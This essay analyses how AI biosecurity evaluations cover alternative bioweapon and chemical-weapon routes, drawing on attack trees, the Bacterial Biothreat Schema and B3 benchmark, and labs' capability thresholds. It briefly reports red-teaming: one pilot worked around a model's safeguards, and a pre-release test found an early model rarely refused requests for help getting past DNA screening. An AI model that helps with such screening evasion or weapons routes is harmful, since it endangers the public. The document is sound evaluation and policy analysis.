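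Measuring AI's effect on the choice of route would not be difficult. Organisers could ask all participants to name a preferred route at the start, give half of them an AI system, and record which route each person used. If 4 of 40 people switched with the internet alone and 14 of 40 switched with AI, that would be direct evidence that AI influenced their choice. Organisers could publish these numbers with letters in place of the routes. Graders would still need to judge whether the new routes were better, because using a model can also lead people to choose a worse one.

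Hong and colleagues recorded chat logs, search histories and requests for materials throughout the trial, so they may be able to check whether people with AI settled on different techniques. The test would be limited because the workflow was fixed, but it would need no new participants.

### What a null result on one workflow supports

The laboratory trial is good evidence that access to mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete this workflow in eight weeks. About 95 per cent of the AI group failed to finish the core tasks, even under the fairly generous conditions of a fully equipped laboratory and models without safety classifiers. The result also counts against the idea that a high score on a written biology test translates directly into laboratory success.

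The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent with the internet and 40.4 per cent with AI, but both were far lower. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, which would be a rise from the internet group's 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

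The upper limit of 2.62 on the effect for a typical task seems more useful to policymakers, but it depends on what counts as typical. The statistical model predicts the effect on another task like the five in the trial, so the limit does not cover a route that relies on different skills. In the computer-based trial, the effect of AI ranged from none to almost fivefold, depending on the test.

Hong and colleagues also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they treated the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. They caution against using the result to estimate the worst case, partly because later models and better tools may help more. The participants also could not switch to another agent or workflow. Applying the result to an attacker who can switch requires assuming that AI would help no more with the alternatives and would not help the attacker find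 them.

The low success rate makes that assumption less plausible. Of the 76 people with only the internet, 71 failed at this workflow, and an attacker who failed would have a strong reason to look for another route. Multiplying the 6.6 per cent chance of success by 1.42 gives about 9.4 per cent. Switching to a route with a 15 per cent chance would help the attacker more, even if the model gave no help in carrying it out.

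## The Bacterial Biothreat Schema and the listing of alternative routes

Even a trial that lets participants choose their own routes shows only the routes they take. Assessors who want wider coverage can list the alternatives before testing. Computer security specialists have long done this with attack trees and technique matrices. In December 2025, researchers published the outline of a comparable list for bacterial weapons.

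### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards, whereas an event tree like the one DHS used starts from a first event and works forwards. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top, and the ways to achieve it, such as cutting the safe open or learning the combination, go below. These form an OR node because the attacker needs only one of them. Steps that are all required form an AND node.

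Analysts can assign a cost to each step at the bottom of the tree and work upwards. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. If a stage has three alternative routes that cost an attacker 90, 60 and 40 units, the stage costs 40. Omitting the 90-unit route doesn't change that result, but omitting the 40-unit route raises it to 60. Even a long list of alternatives can therefore give the wrong answer if it leaves out the cheapest one.

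In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the defender raises the price of the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because another attack becomes the cheapest. Schneier also noted that users of encrypted email worried about the length of their encryption keys when attackers had much easier ways to read the messages. A weapons assessment that tests only the most demanding route at each stage could similarly overlook easier ones.

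Schneier advised analysts to give a draft tree to someone else, who could add attacks they had missed, and to repeat this over several months if necessary. He accepted that they might still miss an attack.

### Technique matrices

A technique matrix arranges the alternatives in columns. The best-known matrix is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each column represents one of the attacker's short-term goals, called a tactic, and its cells list techniques for achieving that goal. Tactics correspond roughly to stages, and techniques to routes. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), MITRE built the first version in 2013 for exercises in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. It published the matrix in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

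A matrix is easier to extend than an attack tree, but it doesn't show which techniques an attacker has to combine. MITRE fills the cells of its matrix from reports of real intrusions. Nobody could build a biological matrix that way, because successful attacks with sophisticated biological weapons are so rare that most of the cells would be empty.

Cybersecurity companies often advertise how much of ATT&CK their products cover. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the rules that three commercial products used to detect intrusions in October 2022, when ATT&CK listed 191 techniques under 14 tactics. Each product had rules for at least 13 of the tactics but for only 48 to 55 per cent of the techniques. When the researchers left out rules for low and medium risks, technique coverage fell to 25 or 26 per cent. A buyer who counted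 only tactics would have thought the coverage almost complete. Tactics here correspond to the stages in a biological misuse assessment, and techniques to the routes.

Coverage of a technique can also be incomplete. Strom and colleagues point out that attackers may have many procedures for one technique, so anyone who claims to cover it should be able to say which procedures they mean. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) reports that security products' ability to see the same technique varied greatly between evaluations, and concludes that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring coverage. Likewise, "route A" in a weapons assessment might include several quite different methods, only one of which the assessors had tested.

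### How the researchers built the schema

The bacterial list comes from *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), the first of three papers by researchers at two private firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group. Its main criticism of earlier benchmarks is that their questions were unconnected. A model might fail 75 per cent of the questions, but if its correct answers to the other 25 per cent together explained how to complete one task, the overall score would understate the danger.

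The Bacterial Biothreat Schema therefore arranges the material in a hierarchy. Categories are broad domains of activity, such as production, and each has one or more elements. Each element has tasks, which are specific activities, and each task has queries, which are questions an attacker might ask to complete it. Prompts, the exact words a tester gives the model, are at the bottom.

The researchers drafted the top two levels of the Bacterial Biothreat Schema and asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. The resulting schema has 9 categories and 27 elements. The same experts then listed the tasks, and 117 remained after the researchers merged duplicates. To write the queries, the researchers recruited seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology, who stood in for less skilled attackers. At least three people, including one expert, worked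 on each task.

This produced 2,991 queries. The researchers cut these to 1,361 by removing those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merging duplicates, and setting aside questions about terrorism in general and items that were finished prompts.

| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 |
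| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 |

The first three categories cover decisions that most other tests fix in advance, including whether to use a biological weapon. They account for 30 of the tasks and about 30 per cent of the queries. A benchmark built on these categories could measure whether a model gives useful advice about what to choose, which a test with a fixed agent can't.

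Ackerman and colleagues chose "schema" over the more usual "chain" because "chain" implies a linear process. Their experts' comments had made clear that weapons development often returns to earlier steps and that there are many alternative pathways. The schema lists seven alternatives for one element of acquisition.

### What the task labels record

The experts labeled each task by necessity. An "Essential" task is necessary for a successful attack, while a "Preferred but not necessary" task only makes success more likely. They also recorded whether a task applied in all situations or depended on the agent, the attacker's objective or the pathway. A pathway-dependent task matters only for certain ways of acquiring, producing or delivering the agent. Finally, the experts classified tasks as technical, operational or a mixture, and rated how much AI might help.

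The necessity and pathway labels are most useful together, because a task can be essential on one pathway and irrelevant on another. In the invented example below, an element has five tasks, and the attacker can complete only the ones a model helps with.

| Task | Necessity | Pathway | Model 1 helps | Model 2 helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential | All | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Essential | A only | Yes | No |
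| 3 | Essential | A only | No | No |
| 4 | Essential | B only | No | Yes |
| 5 | Preferred | All | Yes | No |

Model 1 helps with three of the element's five tasks, and model 2 helps with only two. An attacker can complete the element by pathway A, which requires tasks 1, 2 and 3, or by pathway B, which requires tasks 1 and 4. Model 2 helps with every task in pathway B, whereas model 1 leaves a gap in both pathways. Without the pathway labels, an assessor would see only scores of 60 and 40 per cent and conclude that model 1 was more dangerous. The labels let the assessor rebuild the AND and OR nodes of an attack tree.

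This works only if the labels identify which pathway a task belongs to, and outsiders can't tell whether they do. The only fully labelled examples in the paper are three optional tasks for avoiding the authorities, which apply to every agent, objective and pathway. Ackerman and colleagues also don't say how many of the 117 tasks have each label. If 100 applied to all pathways, the list would contain much less information about alternatives than if 50 did.

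### From queries to prompts

Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, describe how they turned this structure into a test. They collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts by writing them online, holding red-team exercises and searching existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates and weak items and checked whether each prompt could reveal uplift, which left 1,010 prompts linked to the tasks. They call this set the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3).

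The uplift check removed prompts that people could easily answer with ordinary search tools. This is sensible, since a model adds little by repeating what a search engine would find, but it could also reduce route coverage. If route B is simple and well documented, most prompts about it would fail the check, and the final set would concentrate on routes that are harder to research. A novice who had never heard of route B would still benefit if a model recommended it.

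Some prompts that compare routes may have survived. One of the four accepted reasons for including a prompt was that answering it required more analysis than a simple web search, and a comparison could easily meet that criterion. B3's coverage of routes may depend heavily on how many such prompts it contains, and the researchers don't report that number.

### The pilot

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the benchmark on an open-source model. They withheld the model's name because it refused only about 8.1 per cent of prompts when they tried to get around its safeguards. Fifteen experts rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public, each from 0 to 10. A score of 6 met the lower threshold for concern and a score of 8 met the higher one. The weighted risk score combines these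 ratings with others and has its own thresholds.

| Measure | Answers at or above lower threshold | Answers at or above higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger, or both accuracy and completeness | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Danger, accuracy and completeness | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Weighted risk score | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The researchers converted the last three rows into letter grades and averaged them. The model received a B+ under the lower threshold and an A− under the higher one, and the researchers concluded that it posed a relatively low biosecurity risk. Its answers were usually accurate but often lacked the detail needed to carry out a task. They were also rarely original, averaging 1.62 on a novelty scale from 1 (exact repetition of existing ideas) to 5 (almost entirely new ideas).

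Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that there were 942 answers for evaluation and that 124 prompts exceeded the lower threshold for the weighted risk score. If those 124 are the 10.1 per cent in the table, there were about 1,230 answers, not 942. The researchers combined two rounds of testing, so some prompts may have had two answers.

The breakdown by category has a more serious error. For bioweapon determination, 17.9 per cent of answers met the lower threshold for danger and 32.9 per cent met it for completeness, so at most 50.8 per cent could meet the combined standard in the fourth row. The paper reports 90.2 per cent. The other eight categories have the same problem. The overall figure of 47.6 per cent is possible, so the final grades may be right, but the category figures for the combined standard are not usable.

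Ackerman and colleagues also report results by the reason for including each prompt, but not by pathway, agent or necessity, so their own argument against overall scores applies to the pilot. About 10 per cent of answers were dangerous, accurate and complete by the lower threshold. These answers might be of little use to an attacker if they were scattered across unrelated tasks, but a grade of B+ would be far too generous if many of them covered the essential tasks of one pathway. The researchers could check which is the case by sorting the 124 highest-risk prompts by task and pathway, and could publish the counts without the prompts.

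The pilot was more careful about agents than many tests. It used real agents of concern because, the researchers argue, proxies may misrepresent what a model can do. Less may be public about laboratory work with a dangerous agent than with a harmless one, but more about its history as a weapon, so a proxy could overstate or understate a model's abilities. For prompts that named an agent, the researchers chose the agent in advance in one round and assigned one of three at random in the other. Random assignment spread the agents across the benchmark, but no prompt was tested with more than two, so a harmless answer about one agent doesn't rule out a harmful answer to the same prompt about another.

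### What the list leaves out

The schema covers a wider range of alternatives than the other published tests, but only for bacteria. It includes the decision to use bacteria instead of another biological weapon, so the benchmark might detect a model that advised switching to a different kind of agent, but the benchmark has no tasks for carrying out that advice. Ackerman and colleagues hope to extend the method to other biological threats, and acknowledge that their benchmarks don't yet account for AI systems combined with specialised biological tools or automated laboratories.

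The list also depends on what ten experts could think of. As far as the researchers know, nobody involved has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. They acknowledge that unforeseen pathways are always possible and that real attackers may have stronger motives to find them, so they recommend combining benchmarks with red-team exercises.

The instructions to the experts may have narrowed the list further. The researchers asked them to list tasks that would remain core requirements for at least five years, starting with those that seemed most important. This keeps the list from going out of date quickly, but it favours steps common to most attackers over substitutes that new technology has only just made practical. Liu and colleagues recommend basing threat models on both past attempts and abilities that new technology may create. The schema's structure would allow new pathways to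 be added, since each requires changes only to the tasks and elements it affects, but someone would first have to notice them.

Assessors can estimate how many routes they have missed by having two groups of experts list routes independently. Suppose the first group lists 20 routes, the second lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first group has found 12 of the second group's 15, or 80 per cent. If its 20 routes are also 80 per cent of all routes, there are 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing. Experts who have read the same literature will tend to overlook the same routes, so the true number missing is probably higher.

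The ten experts can't provide such an estimate for the schema's categories and elements, because they all worked from the researchers' draft. For the 117 tasks, the overlap between experts may be better evidence. If most tasks came from several experts, the list was probably close to as complete as experts of that kind could make it. If many came from only one, an eleventh expert would probably have added more. However, the researchers merged the duplicates without reporting how many there were.

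### Combinations and the number of tests

Covering alternative routes is more practical than it may seem from the number of combinations, because many combinations don't exist and others need the same skills. The grid below is an invented example that shows six routes through one stage and four classes of agent, W to Z.

| Route | Main skill | Class W | Class X | Class Y | Class Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
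| A | 1 | Possible | Possible | Possible | – |
| B | 1 | Possible | Possible | – | – |
| C | 2 | Possible | – | Possible | Possible |
| D | 2 | – | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| E | 2 | Possible | – | – | Possible |
| F | 3 | – | Possible | Possible | – |

Nine of the grid's 24 combinations don't work, which leaves 15. If routes that need the same skill are about equally hard within a class, assessors need only one test for each skill in each class. Class W needs two tests, X and Y need three each, and Z needs one, for a total of nine. If a result for one class also held for the others, three tests would be enough.

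The savings are larger over several stages. Suppose a pathway has three stages, each with a grid like this one, and the attacker keeps the same class of agent throughout. If every route worked with every class, there would be 4 × 6³ = 864 pathways. With the impossible cells removed, there are 4³ + 4³ + 4³ + 3³ = 219. Assessors could cover them with 45 tests, one for each possible cell in the three grids, or with 27 if they grouped the routes by skill. These numbers hold only if the result at one stage doesn't depend on the route the attacker took at the stage before.

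The shared-skills argument that grouping relies on is weaker when some routes need much less of a skill than others. Assessors who want to rule out a danger should then test the easiest route in each group, because an attacker who fails there will probably fail on harder routes that depend on the same skill. If route E is easier than route C, failure on C is little evidence that the attacker would fail on E.

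Assessors also need to check the empty cells occasionally, because a combination that specialists consider impossible could become possible with better tools or a model that finds a way around the obstacle. Assessors who had deleted the cell would then have no test for that combination.

### Why a coverage percentage can mislead

Computer security researchers usually measure coverage as a proportion. For example, *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) defines a security control's coverage of a tactic as the number of techniques it mitigates divided by the number of techniques under that tactic. The equivalent for a weapons assessment would be the number of cells tested divided by the number of possible cells. This measure would count every cell equally, regardless of how likely an attacker is to use it or how good the test is.

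*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that ATT&CK includes detection guidance for 294 of the 333 techniques relevant to health care, or 88.3 per cent. But it lists an average of five data sources per technique for exfiltration (removing stolen data) and only 0.67 for reconnaissance (choosing and studying a target). Coverage is therefore thinnest in the early phases, when defenders would have the most time to respond.

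An assessor can instead weight each cell by the share of attackers likely to use it:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢtᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of attackers who would choose cell i, and tᵢ is 1 if the assessors have tested that cell and 0 if they haven't. Suppose three of the grid's 15 cells attract 64 per cent of attackers between them, and the other twelve attract 3 per cent each.

| Measure | Assessors test the 12 less popular cells | Assessors test the 3 popular cells |
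|---|---|---|
| Share of cells tested | 80% | 20% |
| Weighted coverage | 36% | 64% |
| Weighted coverage after a model sends half of all attackers to one less popular cell | 68% | 32% |

Testing the twelve less popular cells is four times better by the simple proportion, but testing the three popular cells is better when the cells are weighted. The order reverses again in the last row because the model has changed which cells attackers choose. This is a particular problem for AI assessments because the weights may depend on the system being tested. Assessors who relied on historical preferences would concentrate on the routes attackers already know and leave out those a model might recommend.

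No single percentage solves this problem, but assessors could report coverage under two sets of weights, one based on attackers' present preferences and the other assuming that attackers take the best route available to them. A large gap between the two figures would show that the result depended on attackers not receiving good advice. To set the second weights, experts would have to judge which routes are easiest, and a written record of those judgments would itself be dangerous.

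### The information hazard of a list

Ackerman and colleagues share the ordered list of 117 tasks only with vetted users because they fear it could give an attacker a step-by-step "blueprint". They also left the details of the last four categories out of the public schema, but offer the full version on request to people with an established record of work on AI safety.

This caution seems justified even if every item on the list is public somewhere, because attackers can benefit just from learning which route to choose. A published list of substitutes could help them choose, and one ranked by difficulty would help them more. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by listing behaviours of AI systems instead of biological agents or weapons pathways.

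However, outsiders can't identify what is missing from a list they haven't seen. Schneier's procedure depends on giving the draft to new people, and the ten experts who wrote most of the task list are poorly placed to find their own omissions. The condition for access to the full schema may also exclude some of the best reviewers, such as bacteriologists who could quickly name a missing route but have no record of work on AI safety.

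NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on each tool's risk, with criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. The framework is about software, but a task list could have similar tiers. Companies that test their models might receive the prompts and labels, while a small group of verified specialists could check the whole list for gaps. The public would get only counts, with letters in place of route names, as in the table suggested earlier for OpenAI's 60-question set.

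The counts could be quite informative without revealing the routes themselves. Schneier observed that people can use someone else's attack tree if they know only the value at the top, which he thought would suit a security agency that wanted to restrict knowledge of how attacks work. For each element, assessors could publish how many routes they listed and tested, and whether a model's help was enough to complete any of them. They could also publish how much independent experts' lists overlapped, so that readers could estimate how many routes were missing.

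*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a public standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, already provides for such disclosures, though it covers agents more than routes. In its sample wording, a developer describes its threat model and says that one benchmark is informative even though it doesn't specifically include agents with a history of use as weapons. A developer could write a similar sentence about routes, such as "this test covers one of at least four routes through the stage", while revealing very little.

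Readers would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment about what counts as a separate route. A developer could improve its figures by splitting one tested route into three, or by counting several untested routes as one. The specialists with access to the full list would therefore need to check how the list divides routes and whether it leaves any out, and their independence from the developer would matter as much as their knowledge of biology.

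## Which weapons the companies' thresholds and tests cover

The Bacterial Biothreat Schema covers one class of biological weapon and no chemical ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish capability thresholds, which describe abilities dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds are much broader than the schema and cover both biological and chemical weapons, but much of the published testing concerns only biology.

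### The wording of the thresholds

Anterola and colleagues collected the wording that applied in April 2026, and Anthropic has since rewritten its upper threshold. The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the levels in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording.

| Threshold | Weapons | Who the model helps | Scenario or scale of harm |
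|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Chemical and biological | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Chemical and biological | A well-resourced team | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Known biological or chemical threats | Novices with a basic relevant background | None stated |
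| OpenAI, Critical | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a biological threat the model can engineer by itself | Experts, or nobody | A biological example only |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | "Reference scenarios" with added expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which treats biological and chemical capabilities as one category. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI still used both levels when it released new models in November.

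Only Google DeepMind's threshold refers to scenarios. Read literally, OpenAI's High level includes any known chemical weapon and any way of making it, so a model that gave novices meaningful help by an unfamiliar route would meet it. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the same help would count only if the route belonged to a reference scenario. The threshold doesn't list these scenarios, so its coverage of substitutes depends on which ones the company chooses elsewhere. A fixed set has the advantage that testers know exactly what they have to rule out. OpenAI's wording covers every known threat, but no set of tests could establish that a model gives no meaningful help with any of them.

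The thresholds also leave a gap between novices and experts.

| | Known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Anthropic's non-novel threshold; OpenAI's High | No separate threshold |
| Skilled or well-resourced group | No separate threshold | Anthropic's novel threshold; OpenAI's Critical |

A skilled group that wanted help with a known chemical weapon would be in the lower left cell. OpenAI's framework puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier. This gap would matter mainly for a model that was useful to trained chemists but too technical for beginners, because once a model crosses a novice threshold, the resulting safeguards apply to skilled users too.

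### Anthropic's revised threshold

Anthropic's upper threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many existing models already met this threshold if it was read literally. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risk it was concerned about, and said it would probably change the text.

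It did so on 26 May to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy a novel weapon. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have needed one of a few hundred such specialists. The new text lowers the required scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, but raises the amount of help a model has to give.

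The revision makes the threshold more precise but assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier. Suppose agent A can be developed only with a world-leading specialist, while a team of recent PhD graduates could develop agent B if they knew about it. A model that suggested agent B would remove the team's need for a specialist without replacing the specialist. This help might cross the threshold if Anthropic judges by what the team can achieve, but not if it judges by whether the model matches the specialist's knowledge. Testers who set specialist-level questions would probably miss this kind of help.

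Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold includes chemical weapons by name, but the scale of harm it requires means that in practice it mostly covers biological weapons. Chemical agents don't spread from person to person, so few of them seem capable of causing consequences comparable to COVID-19.

Anthropic's policy does not specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed either threshold. The company says it can't yet give that detail in advance, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. This leaves room to add tests when someone notices a new route, but outsiders can't tell beforehand whether the argument will include evidence on chemical weapons.

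For novel weapons, Anthropic intends to identify "the most concerning specific threat pathways" and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. It could also use the list of pathways to guide its testing.

### Which tests support the verdicts on chemical weapons

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet the High threshold for "Biological and Chemical capabilities". However, in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the headings for the tests of the High and Critical levels refer only to "biological capabilities". A separate section of the card covers biological and chemical threat modelling.

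The same mismatch appears in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved life-science organisations that refuses fewer questions. Under "Biological and Chemical", the addendum lists the four High-level tests described earlier and four others that, judging by their titles, concern predictions about biological systems. None of the titles refers to chemistry, though some of the knowledge questions may deal with chemicals. The model passed three of the four High-level tests when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific abilities and are not a full assessment of the capacity to cause biological harm. The caveat, as Infobae reports it, does not refer to chemical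 harm.

OpenAI did measure the model's ability in chemistry, but as a benefit to users. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6 per cent on a test of medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9 per cent for the previous version. The test does not measure skill in weapons development, so a high score would not show that a model was dangerous. But the result shows that OpenAI can measure chemical skill and that its models' skill has improved quickly. In the same release, the score on genomics more than doubled, from 16.7 to 37.7 per cent, while the score on tasks from working scientists rose by about two-fifths. Progress in one scientific field therefore does not reliably predict progress in another, though part of the difference may come from the tests themselves.

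OpenAI's High level covers biological *or* chemical threats, so evidence on either is enough to meet it. A missing chemical test therefore doesn't make OpenAI's present verdict wrong. The table shows the verdict a company would reach from biological tests alone.

| Dangerous ability in biology | Dangerous ability in chemistry | Verdict from biological tests | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reached | Reached |
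| Yes | No | Reached | Reached |
| No | Yes | Not reached | Reached |
| No | No | Not reached | Not reached |

Only the verdict in the third row is wrong. That case may be uncommon among large general-purpose models, which tend to learn many sciences at once, but it seems more likely for a smaller model or one specialised in chemistry. A developer that wanted to release such a model after it scored poorly in biology would have no evidence about the weapons the model was best able to help with.

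The error can occur only when a company concludes that a model has *not* reached a threshold. Google DeepMind reached that conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, according to Anterola and colleagues. Google DeepMind's threshold covers four kinds of weapon, so the conclusion needs evidence about chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

Anthropic's coverage appears more mixed. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 refers to tests on both chemical and biological weapons, but the two uplift trials discussed earlier concerned biology. Anthropic has treated its lower threshold as provisionally crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The resulting safeguards, like OpenAI's, don't depend on a separate finding about chemistry.

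Outside testing has not necessarily filled the gap. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) independently assesses abilities relevant to biological misuse. It found mixed changes from earlier models, with no clear increase in ability. It also found that an early version, with the system's external filters off, rarely refused requests in a test of getting past DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. This narrow outside test was useful because it found a specific fault that OpenAI could correct before release, but finding a comparable fault in chemistry would require testers to look for it.

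OpenAI has begun to test whether models can find their own approach to a problem, though again in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes EUREKA-Bench, in which a model develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. It says it runs the test because scientific creativity could open avenues of dangerous research that are hard to anticipate. The test gives models some of the free choice of approach that the tests of GPT-6 Astra lacked. But OpenAI calls it exploratory, and a model would not score higher on novelty for finding an old method that was easier.

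### The objection to the focus on pandemics

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that the field focuses too heavily on one kind of attack, a lone individual starting a pandemic with a virus. They welcome the companies' work on pandemics but think it has drawn attention away from chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people, and has left states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

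Their main technical claim is that a pandemic virus is a poor proxy for other weapons. They want separate tests for chemical weapons because developing one involves an entirely different set of technical steps. This is a larger version of the route coverage problem, because the weapons differ in their stages as well as their routes.

The claim is plausible, but Hersman and Nelson offer no test results to support it. Some kinds of help, such as planning a project or avoiding detection, could carry over from one weapon to another. Their article suggests this when it warns that AI can help people bypass export controls and hide their tracks. A developer could partly answer the question by applying the comparison suggested earlier for two routes to matched biological and chemical tasks.

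They also make an argument that doesn't depend on how much harm a chemical attack would do. Someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", so a company that watches only for pandemic threats could miss an early warning. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, pursued both kinds of weapon. But the argument bears more on how companies monitor users than on how they test models before release.

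Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's upper threshold is about a lone novice, so some of the criticism needs qualifying. Since May, Anthropic's has explicitly concerned a well-resourced team, and OpenAI's Critical level includes help to experts. But both thresholds concern novel weapons, so the complaint about groups that would use a known chemical weapon still applies.

Hersman and Nelson also point out that companies can't correct the balance alone. Governments hold classified intelligence about who is pursuing which weapons, while companies know what their models can do and have data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearance could see both kinds of information. This could especially help with choosing scenarios, because outside experts who know which routes are possible may not know which ones attackers are considering.

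### The case for testing biology first

OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but prioritises biological tests "due to the higher potential severity of biological threats". Anthropic's use of COVID-19 as the scale for its upper threshold reflects a similar concern with the worst outcomes.

Setting priorities also implies that testing capacity is limited, although OpenAI doesn't make that argument explicitly in its framework. SecureBio, for example, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. In those 18 days it had to examine several configurations of the model and check an updated version. Chemical tests would need different specialists and tasks, and expert time spent on them might leave less for biology.

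The difference in possible harm is very large. GovAI estimates that if future AI systems crossed two dangerous thresholds, epidemics started by lone attackers would cause an expected 12,000 more deaths a year. The Tokyo subway attack killed 13 people, so it would take more than 900 additional attacks of that size each year to cause as many deaths.

Severity is a good reason to test biology first, but a weaker reason to issue one verdict for both biological and chemical weapons when the tests cover only biology. A company with limited time could publish a biological verdict and state that it had not assessed chemical weapons separately. This would require no extra testing, and a regulator or another laboratory could then see where further tests would be most useful.

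### GovAI's estimate for one scenario

GovAI's estimate covers a single scenario, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. GovAI calls this "just one narrow AI biological misuse pathway" and says that other threats, including non-contagious agents and misuse by states, need separate analysis.

GovAI identifies three barriers that AI could lower in this scenario: finding a virus capable of causing an epidemic, learning the laboratory skills to make it, and planning and carrying out the attack. The main estimate assumes that AI lowers the laboratory and planning barriers. For this assumption to hold, a randomised trial would have to show that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus of a specified complexity. An expert panel like the one in the RAND exercise would also have to rate AI-assisted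 attack plans as satisfactory.

GovAI then combines six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make the virus
- the chance that someone would stop them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would start an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

GovAI used case studies, interviews, forecasting surveys and comparisons with other fields to choose values for these quantities. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the results and gave their own estimates.

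| Estimate | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, GovAI | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, GovAI | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

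The figures in brackets are 90 per cent ranges, which are very wide and overlap with and without AI. If AI also helped attackers discover suitable viruses, GovAI's central estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year. All the estimates assume no further protections, which could lower the risk considerably.

The reviewers' medians were fairly close to GovAI's, which suggests that the estimate isn't just one author's view. However, the reviewers judged the same scenario and the same six quantities, so their agreement isn't evidence that the scenario is the most important one. The ranges also don't account for harm from other pathways. Experts could all find the estimate reasonable and still disagree about the total risk from biological and chemical weapons.

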